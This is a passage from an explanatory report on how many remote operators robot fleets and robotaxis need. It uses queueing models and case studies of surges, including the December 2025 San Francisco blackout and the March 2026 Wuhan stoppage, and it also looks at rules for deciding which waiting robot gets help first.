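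The hardest day was 16 November, when official visitors came to watch and the team launched as many robots as it could. The commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates during the first 35 minutes and about 5% afterwards. Many robots blocked each other near the launch area. The commander would normally have waited for them to find a way out, but stepped in early and issued extra commands because visitors were watching. The longest overload lasted just over three and a half minutes and came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

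Group commands therefore avoid the usual limit only while the robots can solve their own problems. Once the commander has to find out what happened to individual robots, the number of robots matters again.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", and the commanders kept large swarms going for hours in difficult conditions. But there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and practised with it every week, so the results do not show whether a less experienced person could do the job. The main measurements were of workload and do not show how many decisions were correct.

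The commanders also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and restarted drones that the simulated enemies had disabled. Another OFFSET team divided its work into five roles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Its "swarm commander" planned the mission, while a separate operator controlled the robots. A team with a hundred robots per commander therefore has far fewer robots per employee.

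### Wrong answers under pressure

Remote assistants for robotaxis mostly answer questions about individual cars, so the main risk from a heavy workload is a late or wrong answer. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and time, which can conflict because an assistant can often save time by checking less carefully. If having more cars to support made assistants hurry, average handling time might fall while errors rose.

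No published evidence links the Waymo agent's wrong answer in the Austin school-bus case to workload. The NTSB's preliminary account omits how long the agent took to reply, how many requests the agent had already handled that morning and whether other requests were waiting.

The account suggests another possible cause. It was daylight and clear, but three vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before it requested help, and a fourth passed before the agent replied. An agent who saw other traffic keep moving might have assumed that the bus's signals were off. This is only a guess, and a busy agent might be more likely to judge the signals by the traffic.

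Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the seven companies' replies, whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. A delay seems an unlikely explanation, since the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan, not overseas.

A company could test whether workload causes such mistakes by comparing the share of wrong answers at busy and quiet times, using requests of similar difficulty. Outsiders can't do this, or even estimate how busy the agents are. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

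## How long does a robot wait for an answer?

In the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, each robot requests help about once an hour, and each request takes two minutes. If five operators shared the work, a robot would wait about 24 seconds on average. If each operator looked after a fixed set of 20 robots, the average wait would be 4 minutes, although nobody would be any busier. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how the wait depends on the number of operators sharing the work and their spare time, as well as on the number of robots per operator.

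### Random requests

Robots have to wait because requests come at irregular times. The fleet sends 100 requests an hour, or one every 36 seconds on average. If the robots get into trouble independently, about one minute in five passes without a request, but once or twice an hour, five or more arrive within a minute. The fan-out formula, which gives 31 robots, doesn't account for this irregularity.

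The simplest case is one operator with 20 robots. Their 20 requests an hour take 40 minutes, so two requests in three arrive while the operator is busy. Queueing models usually assume that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few are much longer than average. The mean wait is then:

mean wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation) = 2 × 0.67 / 0.33 = 4 minutes

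This average includes the third of requests that the operator opens immediately. The rest wait six minutes on average.

### The Erlang C formula

For several operators who share one queue, call centres use the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917. Its main input is the load, the average number of operators that the requests keep busy:

load = requests per hour × handling time in hours = 100 × 2/60 = 3.33 operators

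The formula works out how often all the operators are busy at once. It gives each possible situation a weight, and the weights show how common the situations are relative to each other. With load a and m operators, the weight for k busy operators is a^k / k! as long as at least one operator is free. All the situations in which nobody is free, whatever the length of the queue, together have this weight:

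weight for "all busy" = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)

With a load of 3.33 and five operators, the weights for zero to four busy operators are 1, 3.33, 5.56, 6.17 and 5.14, which add up to 21.2. The weight for "all busy" is 10.3. A request therefore has to wait in 10.3 cases out of 31.5, or 33% of the time. The mean wait follows from that:

mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time / (m − a) = 0.33 × 2 / 1.67 = 0.39 minutes, or about 24 seconds

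| Operators and robots | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Requests waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operator, 20 robots | 67% | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 5 operators, 100 robots | 67% | 33% | 24 seconds | 0.5% |
| 4 operators, 100 robots | 83% | 66% | 2 minutes | 12% |
| 5 operators, 135 robots | 90% | 76% | 3 minutes | 22% |

The first two rows show the gain from pooling: in a pool, a robot waits only if all five operators are busy.

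*Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) points out that the Erlang C formula covers only one type of call and assumes that nobody gives up waiting. Waymo's cars often don't fit the second assumption, because their software usually resolves the question before the agent answers. If those requests leave the queue, the others move up, and Erlang C overestimates the wait. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, which is false when a closed bridge stops 50 cars at once.

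### Why waits rise steeply

Adding robots has little effect on the wait at first and a very large effect later. The table gives mean waits with two-minute requests.

| Utilisation | One operator | Five operators in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 67% | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 7 minutes |

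Waits grow quickly as operators get busier because operators can clear a backlog only in their spare time. Suppose an unusually busy spell leaves one operator with ten minutes of extra work. An operator who is normally busy two thirds of the time needs about 30 minutes to catch up, because new requests keep coming. At 90% utilisation, catching up takes about 100 minutes, and another busy spell is likely to come before then. Going from 90% to 95% utilisation halves the spare time and roughly doubles the wait.

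The fan-out formula allows 31 robots per operator, which would put the pool past the end of this table. Five operators would have 155 robots sending 155 requests an hour, but they can handle only 150. According to Erlang C, the queue would keep growing by five requests an hour.

### When a waiting robot can't ask again

That last result is too pessimistic for many real fleets. Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many robots are already waiting. But a robot that has stopped for help usually can't run into a new problem until someone has helped it, so requests arrive more slowly as more robots wait.

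The finite-fleet model takes this into account. Queueing theorists often call it the "machine repairman" model, after a mechanic who looks after a fixed number of factory machines. Each robot runs alone for 60 minutes on average, waits for an operator, gets two minutes of help and starts again. The table compares the model's mean waits with those from Erlang C.

| Operators and robots | Mean wait, Erlang C | Mean wait, finite fleet | Robots running, finite fleet |
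|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operator, 20 robots | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 18.6 |
| 5 operators, 100 robots | 24 seconds | 17 seconds | 96 |
| 5 operators, 135 robots | 3 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 128 |
| 5 operators, 155 robots | no limit | 3.4 minutes | 142 |

When operators work as a pool, even 31 robots per operator is possible, with an average wait of 3.4 minutes. A single operator with 31 robots would keep each one waiting about 8 minutes. Only about 27 robots would be running at any moment, compared with 30 if requests came at perfectly regular intervals.

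The waits are shorter partly because stuck robots are not doing any work. A company that judges its remote staff by waiting time alone could therefore underestimate the effect of having too few staff, so it should also count how many robots are running.

The right model depends on what the robot does while it waits. The finite-fleet model suits Motional's cars, which stop before requesting help. Erlang C probably fits Waymo's cars better, since they keep driving where they can and may run into another problem. The two models give similar answers when few robots are waiting and differ most for small fleets and very busy operators.

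### Why large pools can have higher ratios

A company with 3,000 robots like these would need fewer operators per robot. The robots would create enough work to keep 100 operators constantly busy. By Erlang C, 108 operators would be enough to keep the chance of waiting at 33%, the same as with five operators for 100 robots. Each operator would supervise about 28 robots instead of 20, and the mean wait would fall from 24 seconds to about 5.

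Random ups and downs in requests partly cancel out in a large fleet. The number of requests in progress typically varies by about the square root of the load, which is 10 requests (10%) for a load of 100 and 1.8 requests (55%) for a load of 3.33. The small pool therefore needs much more spare capacity relative to its load.

Managers use this as a rule of thumb called square-root staffing:

operators needed = load + margin × √load

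The margin depends on how good the service has to be. It is about 0.9 with five operators for 100 robots. The same margin gives 109 operators for 3,000 robots, one more than the exact answer. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) traces the idea to Erlang and credits the mathematicians Halfin and Whitt with formalising it. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) proves that the approximation's error shrinks uniformly across different margins as the system grows.

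A large pool of operators also needs a smaller percentage increase in staff to improve service. To cut the chance of waiting from 33% to below 1%, the small company would need nine operators instead of five, an increase of 80%, while the large one would need 125 instead of 108, an increase of 16%.

But a large pool that runs this close to capacity is more vulnerable than a small one to a bad forecast of the request rate. If requests rose by 10%, the large fleet's load would be 110, more than its 108 operators could handle, and under Erlang C the queue would grow without limit. The same increase would lengthen the small fleet's wait only from 24 to about 39 seconds.

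The 108 operators would be busy 93% of the time, far above the 70% limit that Cummings and Mitchell cite. A company that kept to that limit would need 143 operators, which is back to 21 robots per operator, and its robots would hardly ever wait. The queue limits the ratio in a small pool, but in a large one the limit is more likely to be how busy a person can be for a whole shift.

### The longest waits

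A mean wait of 24 seconds sounds harmless, but hardly any robot waits 24 seconds. Two thirds don't wait at all, and the rest wait 72 seconds on average. One request in 20 waits more than two and a quarter minutes. Erlang C gives the share of requests that wait longer than any time t:

share waiting longer than t = chance of waiting × e^(−(m − a) × t / handling time)

With five operators and 100 robots, 0.5% of requests wait more than five minutes, or about 12 a day if the fleet runs around the clock. With 135 robots and the same five operators, 22% wait that long, or about 700 a day. Adding 35% more robots increases the number of long waits almost sixtyfold.

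These long waits matter more than the mean because the harm grows faster than the wait. Ten cars that each pause for 30 seconds are a minor nuisance, while one car that blocks a junction for five minutes can hold up a bus or an ambulance. Call centres therefore usually aim to answer a set share of calls in time, typically 80% within 20 seconds. The pool of five would narrowly miss that target, answering 75% in time, and a sixth operator would raise the share to about 90%.

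Companies publish little about the longest waits. Markey asked for both average and worst-case times, but Waymo's reply gives only an average of some seconds between a request and an agent's advice. That average could include hardly any long waits or quite a few, depending on how many requests agents answer almost immediately.

### Uneven requests and specialised staff

Two companies with the same average handling time can have very different waits. Suppose 95% of requests take one minute and 5% take 21 minutes, perhaps because of a collision or a distressed passenger. The average is still two minutes, but with a single operator and 20 robots, the robots would wait 11.5 minutes on average instead of 4, because every robot behind a long request has to wait for it to finish. If every request took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be 2 minutes. Waits grow less when several operators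 share the requests, since a long request occupies only one of them, but a standard approximation still gives a wait of about a minute, instead of 24 seconds, for five operators and 100 robots.

Certification rules like Waymo's can also lengthen waits, because they split the pool of operators. Suppose three operators in the hypothetical fleet handle only one kind of request, which comes 60 times an hour, and the other two handle only a second kind, which comes 40 times an hour. The operators are still busy two thirds of the time, but the mean wait rises to 53 seconds for the first kind and 96 seconds for the second.

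The company can recover much of this loss if the specialists also take ordinary requests when they are idle. A separate team for long problems can also help the quick requests, which are the majority, because they no longer wait behind a collision. But that team has to be large enough. If it had two specialists, the 21-minute requests from the earlier example, arriving five times an hour, would wait about 35 minutes.

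Operators may also have other duties. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that called on hospital porters for help. The porters' schedule kept them busy only 47% of the time before the robots came, but adding two robots still raised the share of late deliveries by 0.37 percentage points, and of late urgent deliveries by 0.82. One robot needed about 29 minutes of help a day, and four needed nearly 100. In another simulation, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), robot deliveries were later than human ones, and the gap more than doubled when the hospital had only 44 porters, because the robots needed help from the same people.

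### Studies of vehicle fleets

Several studies apply these models to driverless cars, using far lower request rates than the hypothetical fleet's. In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle in the country drove itself. No company had published how often its cars asked for help, so Goodall instead used how often the software in Waymo's test cars failed or their safety drivers took over. In 2018, these "disengagements" happened about once every 397 hours of driving.

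Goodall then set a very strict target. A vehicle should need help and find every operator busy no more often than a human driver falls suddenly ill, which Goodall put at about 2.3 times in ten million hours. If each request took five minutes, the country would need 19,072 operators, enough to cover two shifts and days off. That is roughly 4,500 vehicles per operator on duty in the busiest hour.

Goodall found that cutting the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators, as expected from the square-root rule for a pool of thousands. The request rate and handling time affect staffing far more. If each vehicle asked for help once an hour and each request took ten minutes, the total would be 14.4 million operators, more than three times the number of Americans who then drove for a living.

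Goodall also applied the model to Uber's worldwide traffic. At the same request rate and five minutes per request, Uber would need 208 operators, with about 52 on duty at once. That is about 2,600 vehicles per operator, compared with 4,500 in the larger pool, and the difference is due only to pool size.

American cities differ in the same way. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, assumed that 10% of driving was driverless, that driverless cars needed help once every 11,000 miles and that each request took ten minutes. They also assumed enough staff for an operator to be free for all but one request in a thousand. At the busiest time, New York would need 103 operators and Buffalo 13. New York would therefore need about eight times as many operators, although its residents drive about 17 times as many miles.

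Hampshire and colleagues also calculated how many operators a city would need if it instead promised an average wait of 20 seconds for the cars that have to wait. If each request takes ten minutes to handle, operators become free often enough only when there are 30 more of them than the load requires, whatever the size of the city. Buffalo would then need 35 operators instead of 13, while New York would need 108 instead of 103.

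The estimate that one remote operator could replace 14,840 human drivers comes from comparing the miles one operator can support with the miles an average American drives in a year. Most of those people are not driving at any given moment, so the number of robots per operator would be much lower.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), by some of the same researchers, studies a system in which each request goes to many people at once. When a car predicts trouble, it sends simulations of what might happen next to a crowd of operators, who say what the car should do in each. Asking more people makes the advice more reliable, but doubling the number of people per request exactly doubles the staff. With groups of about 500, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would save few operators, if any, compared with putting a safety driver in every car. Larger fleets would still benefit from scale,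 with operators busy 87% of the time in New York at the busiest hour, compared with 73% in Phoenix.

Remote driving leaves much less room for high ratios, because the handling time is the whole drive. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 125 remote drivers could do the work of 250 truck drivers, because a remote driver can switch to another truck while the first stands between trips. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) modelled taxis steered by a remote driver for the whole trip. The effect of having fewer drivers than vehicles depended on how many vehicles the company had relative to its workload.

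Waymo's own figures suggest that the request rates in the studies of remote assistance are much too low. According to its letter, its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, with about 70 agents on duty. If those cars had requested help once every 11,000 miles, the whole fleet would have sent about two requests an hour. At ten minutes each, those requests would keep one agent busy for about a third of the time, which is far too little work to need 70 agents.

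The likely explanation is that disengagements and requests for help are different things. Waymo's cars may send a request even when they could proceed without an answer, and some requests only check whether a car is clean. Goodall warned that future cars might request help more often than the disengagement reports suggested. The studies are therefore a better guide to how staffing changes with fleet size than to how many robots one operator can serve today.

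## What happens when many robots ask for help at once?

A surge is a burst of requests with a common cause, such as a power cut or a flood. Operators who easily handle a fleet's normal requests can fall far behind within half an hour during one. The Erlang C queueing formula can't predict this because it treats requests as independent. The best-documented surge happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when stopped robotaxis held up traffic, buses and an ambulance during a blackout.

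### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outages began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Many traffic lights in the area went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Unlike in most other situations, the cars then waited in place until an agent replied.

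Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started recalling cars because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

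Waymo has not explained why the surge came so long after the lights failed. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so unlit junctions may have become harder for the software to judge, but this is a guess.

The number of junctions doesn't explain the backlog either. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If 7,000 crossings had all fallen within five hours and each had needed a one-minute confirmation, they would have kept about 23 agents busy on average. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. The requests must have been heavily bunched, taken much longer than a minute each, or reached only some of the agents.

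Poor queue management is another possibility. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that weak systems for ranking and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone. Smith also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who responds to a car at the back of such a jam can't get it moving until someone frees the car in front.

### How many cars stopped?

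SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled that evening, but Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops among the 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., or almost two stops per car. The state counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't proceed without outside help, although Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. The total also includes some stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals.

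The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other 63. Waymo first withheld its figures as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At a city hearing in March 2026, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### The effect on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move another Waymo car to make room for more crews.

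Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but didn't clear the cars already on the streets.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline.

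The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. In both cases, the mayor had to contact Waymo.

### A surge in the fleet of 100 robots

A surge can develop quickly in the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots. Its five operators normally keep about 96 robots running, and robots wait an average of 17 seconds for help. Suppose a blackout makes each robot ask for help after 20 minutes instead of 60.

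The five operators can handle 150 requests an hour. A running robot now sends three an hour, so the operators can keep only 50 robots running:

robots running = requests handled per hour / requests per running robot per hour = 150 / 3 = 50

Another five robots are getting help, and 45 are waiting about 18 minutes each. The request rate has tripled, but the wait is more than 60 times as long.

Most of the stoppages happen early. Only about 60 robots are still running after half an hour, and about 53 after 55 minutes. Waymo suspended its service roughly 55 minutes after its requests surged. In the hypothetical fleet, a response that late would not prevent most of the stoppages.

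After the power came back and every robot returned to one request an hour, the five operators would still need about 36 minutes to clear the backlog.

### Why pooling fails

The random ups and downs that partly cancel out in a large pool don't do so if the same event affects all the robots.

When requests were independent, the number in progress typically varied around its average by 55% in the fleet of 100 robots and 10% in the fleet of 3,000. If requests instead came in batches, each from a tenth of the fleet at once, the typical variation would be about 128% in the small fleet and 123% in the large one, so almost all the benefit of a larger fleet would disappear.

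A company that operates in several cities can still shift operators to the one in trouble. Suppose the 3,000 robots are spread evenly over six cities, with 108 operators in total, and a blackout in one city triples its request rate. If each city's 18 operators served only that city, robots in the blacked-out city would wait about 34 minutes and those elsewhere less than a minute. If all the operators worked as one pool, robots in all six cities would wait about six and a half minutes.

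The total number of waiting robots would be roughly the same. One pool is probably still better, because very long waits do the most harm, but it causes delays in five cities that have power.

### Staffing for batches

Daw and colleagues studied this kind of queue because, in their model, each car's request goes to many people at once. Their mathematics applies to any large batch of work, and they cite disasters and mass-casualty emergencies as other examples.

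When robots ask for help in large batches, the number of open requests jumps as each batch arrives and then falls. While every operator is busy, it falls at a constant rate, however many robots are waiting. Once some operators are free, it falls more and more slowly as operators finish the last requests.

Suppose a closed bridge stops 20 of the hypothetical fleet's robots at once. Normal requests already take up the time of 3.33 of the five operators. The remaining 1.67 can handle 50 extra requests an hour, so the batch takes about 24 minutes to clear. A batch of 40 would take about 48 minutes. A larger company with twice the spare staff would take just as long to clear a batch twice the size.

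Batches also make it harder to define good service. Daw and colleagues distinguish between having an operator free when a batch arrives and having enough free for the whole batch. The two standards are the same for single requests, but for the 20 robots at the bridge, the first would require one free operator and the second would require 20.

Daw and colleagues conclude that batches have a "pronounced effect" on service. But they calculated staffing for requests shared among many people, so their results do not show how many operators a robotaxi company needs during a blackout.

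### When the cars lose contact

More operators would probably not have prevented the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways at 8:57 p.m., according to a police notice reported by TechNode (2026). Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) puts the number at nearly 100, while a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100. Some drivers rear-ended stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

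Police provisionally blamed a system malfunction. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that their fallback was to stop where they were. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If that explanation is right, the operators probably couldn't reach the cars either. Passengers had mixed success calling for help. One reached customer service less than 20 seconds after pressing the emergency button. The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and told the passenger to get out. Another said the system had repeatedly cut off emergency calls from the car and that customer service had answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). At least one passenger spent nearly two hours on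 an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day and restarted it only in early August, in a few outer districts. The city opened an investigation, and in mid-April three national ministries ordered the whole industry to improve safety. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Existing fleets kept growing in the meantime. Pony.ai, for example, added about 250 cars in two months.

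A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require the car's own software to respond sensibly without relying on a remote operator if communication becomes unreliable or remote assistance fails.

During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. A car waiting for an operator does much less harm at the roadside than in a junction. An operator told Wong about spending several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers, which was "tense and incredibly busy". The account doesn't include the number of cars involved or how long passengers waited for a call.

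### Later surges in 2026

Requests for help can surge even when the robots are working properly. Over the Labour Day holiday in May 2026, Pony.ai's cars made about 3,000 trips from a series of concerts in Guangzhou over four nights. Many passengers had never used a robotaxi before, and there was a rush of calls after each concert as they pressed the customer service button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change their destination.

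On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio park. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. Remote agents can't recharge a battery, so this surge was partly a problem for roadside crews.

A storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*).

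### Reserve staff, fewer questions or fewer cars

A company can prepare for a surge by keeping more operators available, reducing the number of requests or taking robots off the road. The table compares these options for the hypothetical fleet during the blackout, once the queue has settled.

| Response | Operators | Robots on the road | Robots running | Robots waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
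| None | 5 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 18 minutes |
| Add six operators | 11 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 17 seconds |
| Halve the requests | 5 | 100 | 91 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Withdraw half the robots | 5 | 50 | 43 | 2 | 1 minute |

Reserve operators give the shortest wait, but keeping them at their desks all the time is expensive. The ratio would fall from 20 robots per operator to nine. Staffing each desk around the clock takes four employees, so the company would need 24 more people, and the 11 operators would be busy only 30% of the time on a normal day. Calling in trained staff from other jobs would cost less, but they would have to arrive within minutes to prevent most of the backlog.

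Halving the requests keeps about as many robots running without extra staff. Waymo chose a version of this after the blackout. It can now mark an area as having no power, and cars there can cross dark junctions without asking an agent. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

The drawback is that nobody checks those decisions. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and has not published how often an agent's answer changed what a car did. Removing the confirmations took away an important safeguard if agents often stopped cars from entering busy junctions, but made little difference if they almost always said yes.

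This remedy also works only for problems the company has foreseen. Telling cars about a power cut doesn't help them with floods or fireworks traffic. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept meeting unexpected situations as the service spread to 15 American cities.

The company can withdraw robots without knowing the cause. In the table, taking 50 robots off the road reduces the number running by only seven, because most of the 50 would have been stuck anyway. The company still loses trips, and passengers may lose their transport when they need it most.

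Zoox's normal procedures include withdrawing robotaxis when its operators get too busy, according to its letter to Markey. Zoox can also transfer work to another centre, but that helps only if the other centre has operators free.

Zoox did not tell Markey how busy operators have to be before it withdraws cars. Utilisation is a useful early warning, but it can't rise above 100%, so it doesn't distinguish a small overload from a huge one. A company also needs to watch how many requests are waiting and how quickly that number is growing.

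Withdrawn cars also need somewhere to go. A car that has to cross ten junctions with no working traffic lights to reach its depot may send more requests for help than one that parks nearby. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

Emergency crews need a way to reach the company even when its operators are overloaded. Waymo told the March hearing that it now keeps a line open for large events and has given hotline staff more training, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco wants the state to go further and require companies to have emergency plans, test them with local agencies, and update them as their fleets grow.

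## Can software decide which robot gets the operator first?

Software can choose the order in which operators help waiting robots, and in one simulation a good rule cut the robots' idle time by up to 68%. The choice depends on estimates of how much harm each robot does while it waits and how long its request will take. If the estimates are wrong, the robot that most urgently needs help can get it last. Robotaxi companies disclose little about their rules, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

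### Three cars waiting for one operator

Suppose three robotaxis are waiting when an operator becomes free. The first to request help is parked with a passenger who wants a new destination. It needs two minutes of the operator's time and is delaying one person. The second has had a minor collision and is blocking a bus. It needs ten minutes and is delaying 12 people. The third has stopped at a junction because it cannot determine which lane is closed. It needs four minutes and is delaying 10 people.

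The table shows total delay in person-minutes, counted until the operator closes each request. First come, first served gives 1 × 2 + 12 × 12 + 10 × 16 = 306.

| Rule | Order | Mean wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Parked, collision, junction | 4.7 minutes | 306 |
| Shortest job first | Parked, junction, collision | 2.7 minutes | 254 |
| Most people first | Collision, junction, parked | 8 minutes | 276 |
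| Most people per minute of work | Junction, collision, parked | 6 minutes | 224 |

The last rule divides the number of people held up by the handling time, which gives 2.5 for the junction, 1.2 for the collision and 0.5 for the parked car. Helping the junction car before the collision makes 12 people wait four extra minutes, or 48 person-minutes, while the reverse order makes ten people wait ten extra minutes, or 100 person-minutes. Scheduling theorists call this rule "weighted shortest processing time", and it always gives the lowest total harm when one operator faces a fixed set of requests whose harm grows steadily.

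The best order has a longer mean wait than first come, first served. A company that judged its queue by mean wait alone would choose shortest job first and serve the bus last.

Shortest job first has a similar drawback when requests keep arriving. In the earlier example, one operator had 20 robots, and most requests took one minute but a few took 21. Taking short requests first would cut the mean wait from 11.5 minutes to about 6, but the long requests, which might be the collisions and distressed passengers, would wait about 17 minutes.

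The software also has to estimate how long a request will take to handle before anyone opens it. That is easy for a check on whether a car is clean, but much harder for a call from an angry passenger.

### Robots that decide not to wait

A robot can sometimes try to solve its problem alone instead of joining the queue, which queueing theorists call balking. In a model that Naor published in 1969, a customer joins only if the help is worth at least as much as the wait costs:

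join if value of help ≥ number of customers ahead × handling time × cost of waiting per minute

If help is worth ten minutes of a robot's time and each request takes two minutes, the robot should join the queue behind five others but not six.

Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) point out in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* that this rule ignores the consequences of balking and then failing. They simulated one operator supervising five boats that monitored water at 30 locations. Without help, a boat failed 90% of the time if its battery was low, 40% if it was crossing a dangerous area and 20% if it was about to lose its connection. Each failure took up extra operator time. The boats learned by trial and error when to ask for help, over more than 4,000 practice runs.

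Boats that could see the length of the queue spent up to 68% less time idle than boats that always joined and waited their turn. They also did better than boats served in shortest-job-first order. Knowing the queue length cut the average waiting time by 40% compared with learning without it.

A robotaxi company should probably expect less. Requests in the simulation came at 93% of the rate the operator could handle, and at that load even a small reduction in requests shortens the queue a lot. A failed boat also caused only a delay, whereas a robotaxi that guessed wrongly about a closed lane could hit somebody.

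The software that manages the queue can also refuse requests. *Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) simulated one operator and ten robots searching for objects. The penalty was 30 points for a wrong detection, and 1.5 points times the robot's place in the queue for getting help. The robots' sensors were right 70% of the time, so the average penalty without help was 9 points, and help was worth having only in the first five places. The software filled the queue from the back, giving the last place to the robot that lost least by waiting another turn.

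Jiang and Wang then replaced the simple averages with a model of human regret, which reproduces the caution that leads people to buy insurance. With this model, more robots asked for help, and at one point seven were waiting, so copying human caution can give the operator more work.

Someone has to set the penalties in all these rules. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, instead trained software on records of how useful past interventions had been and how much progress robots had made alone. In real-time missions with people, the robots explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. The software helped novices and did not make experts perform worse.

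### Advice for the operator

An advising agent is software that recommends the operator's next action, but the operator can ignore the advice. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2015) tested one on a search-and-rescue task with 44 non-experts. They found that it improved both the team's performance and the operators' satisfaction.

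A longer paper with the same title, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017), added a simulated warehouse where one worker and ten robots had to fill 26 orders in 12.5 minutes despite nine malfunctions. For each action the worker could take, the agent estimated how long an average person would need, what state the warehouse would then be in, and how many orders a minute the robots could fill from there. It recommended the action with the best expected result. Other versions also considered the one or two actions after that.

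The agents significantly improved people's performance in both tasks. Looking further ahead gave better results in the warehouse, but technically minded people followed the simpler agent's advice more often, possibly because they could see the point of it more easily.

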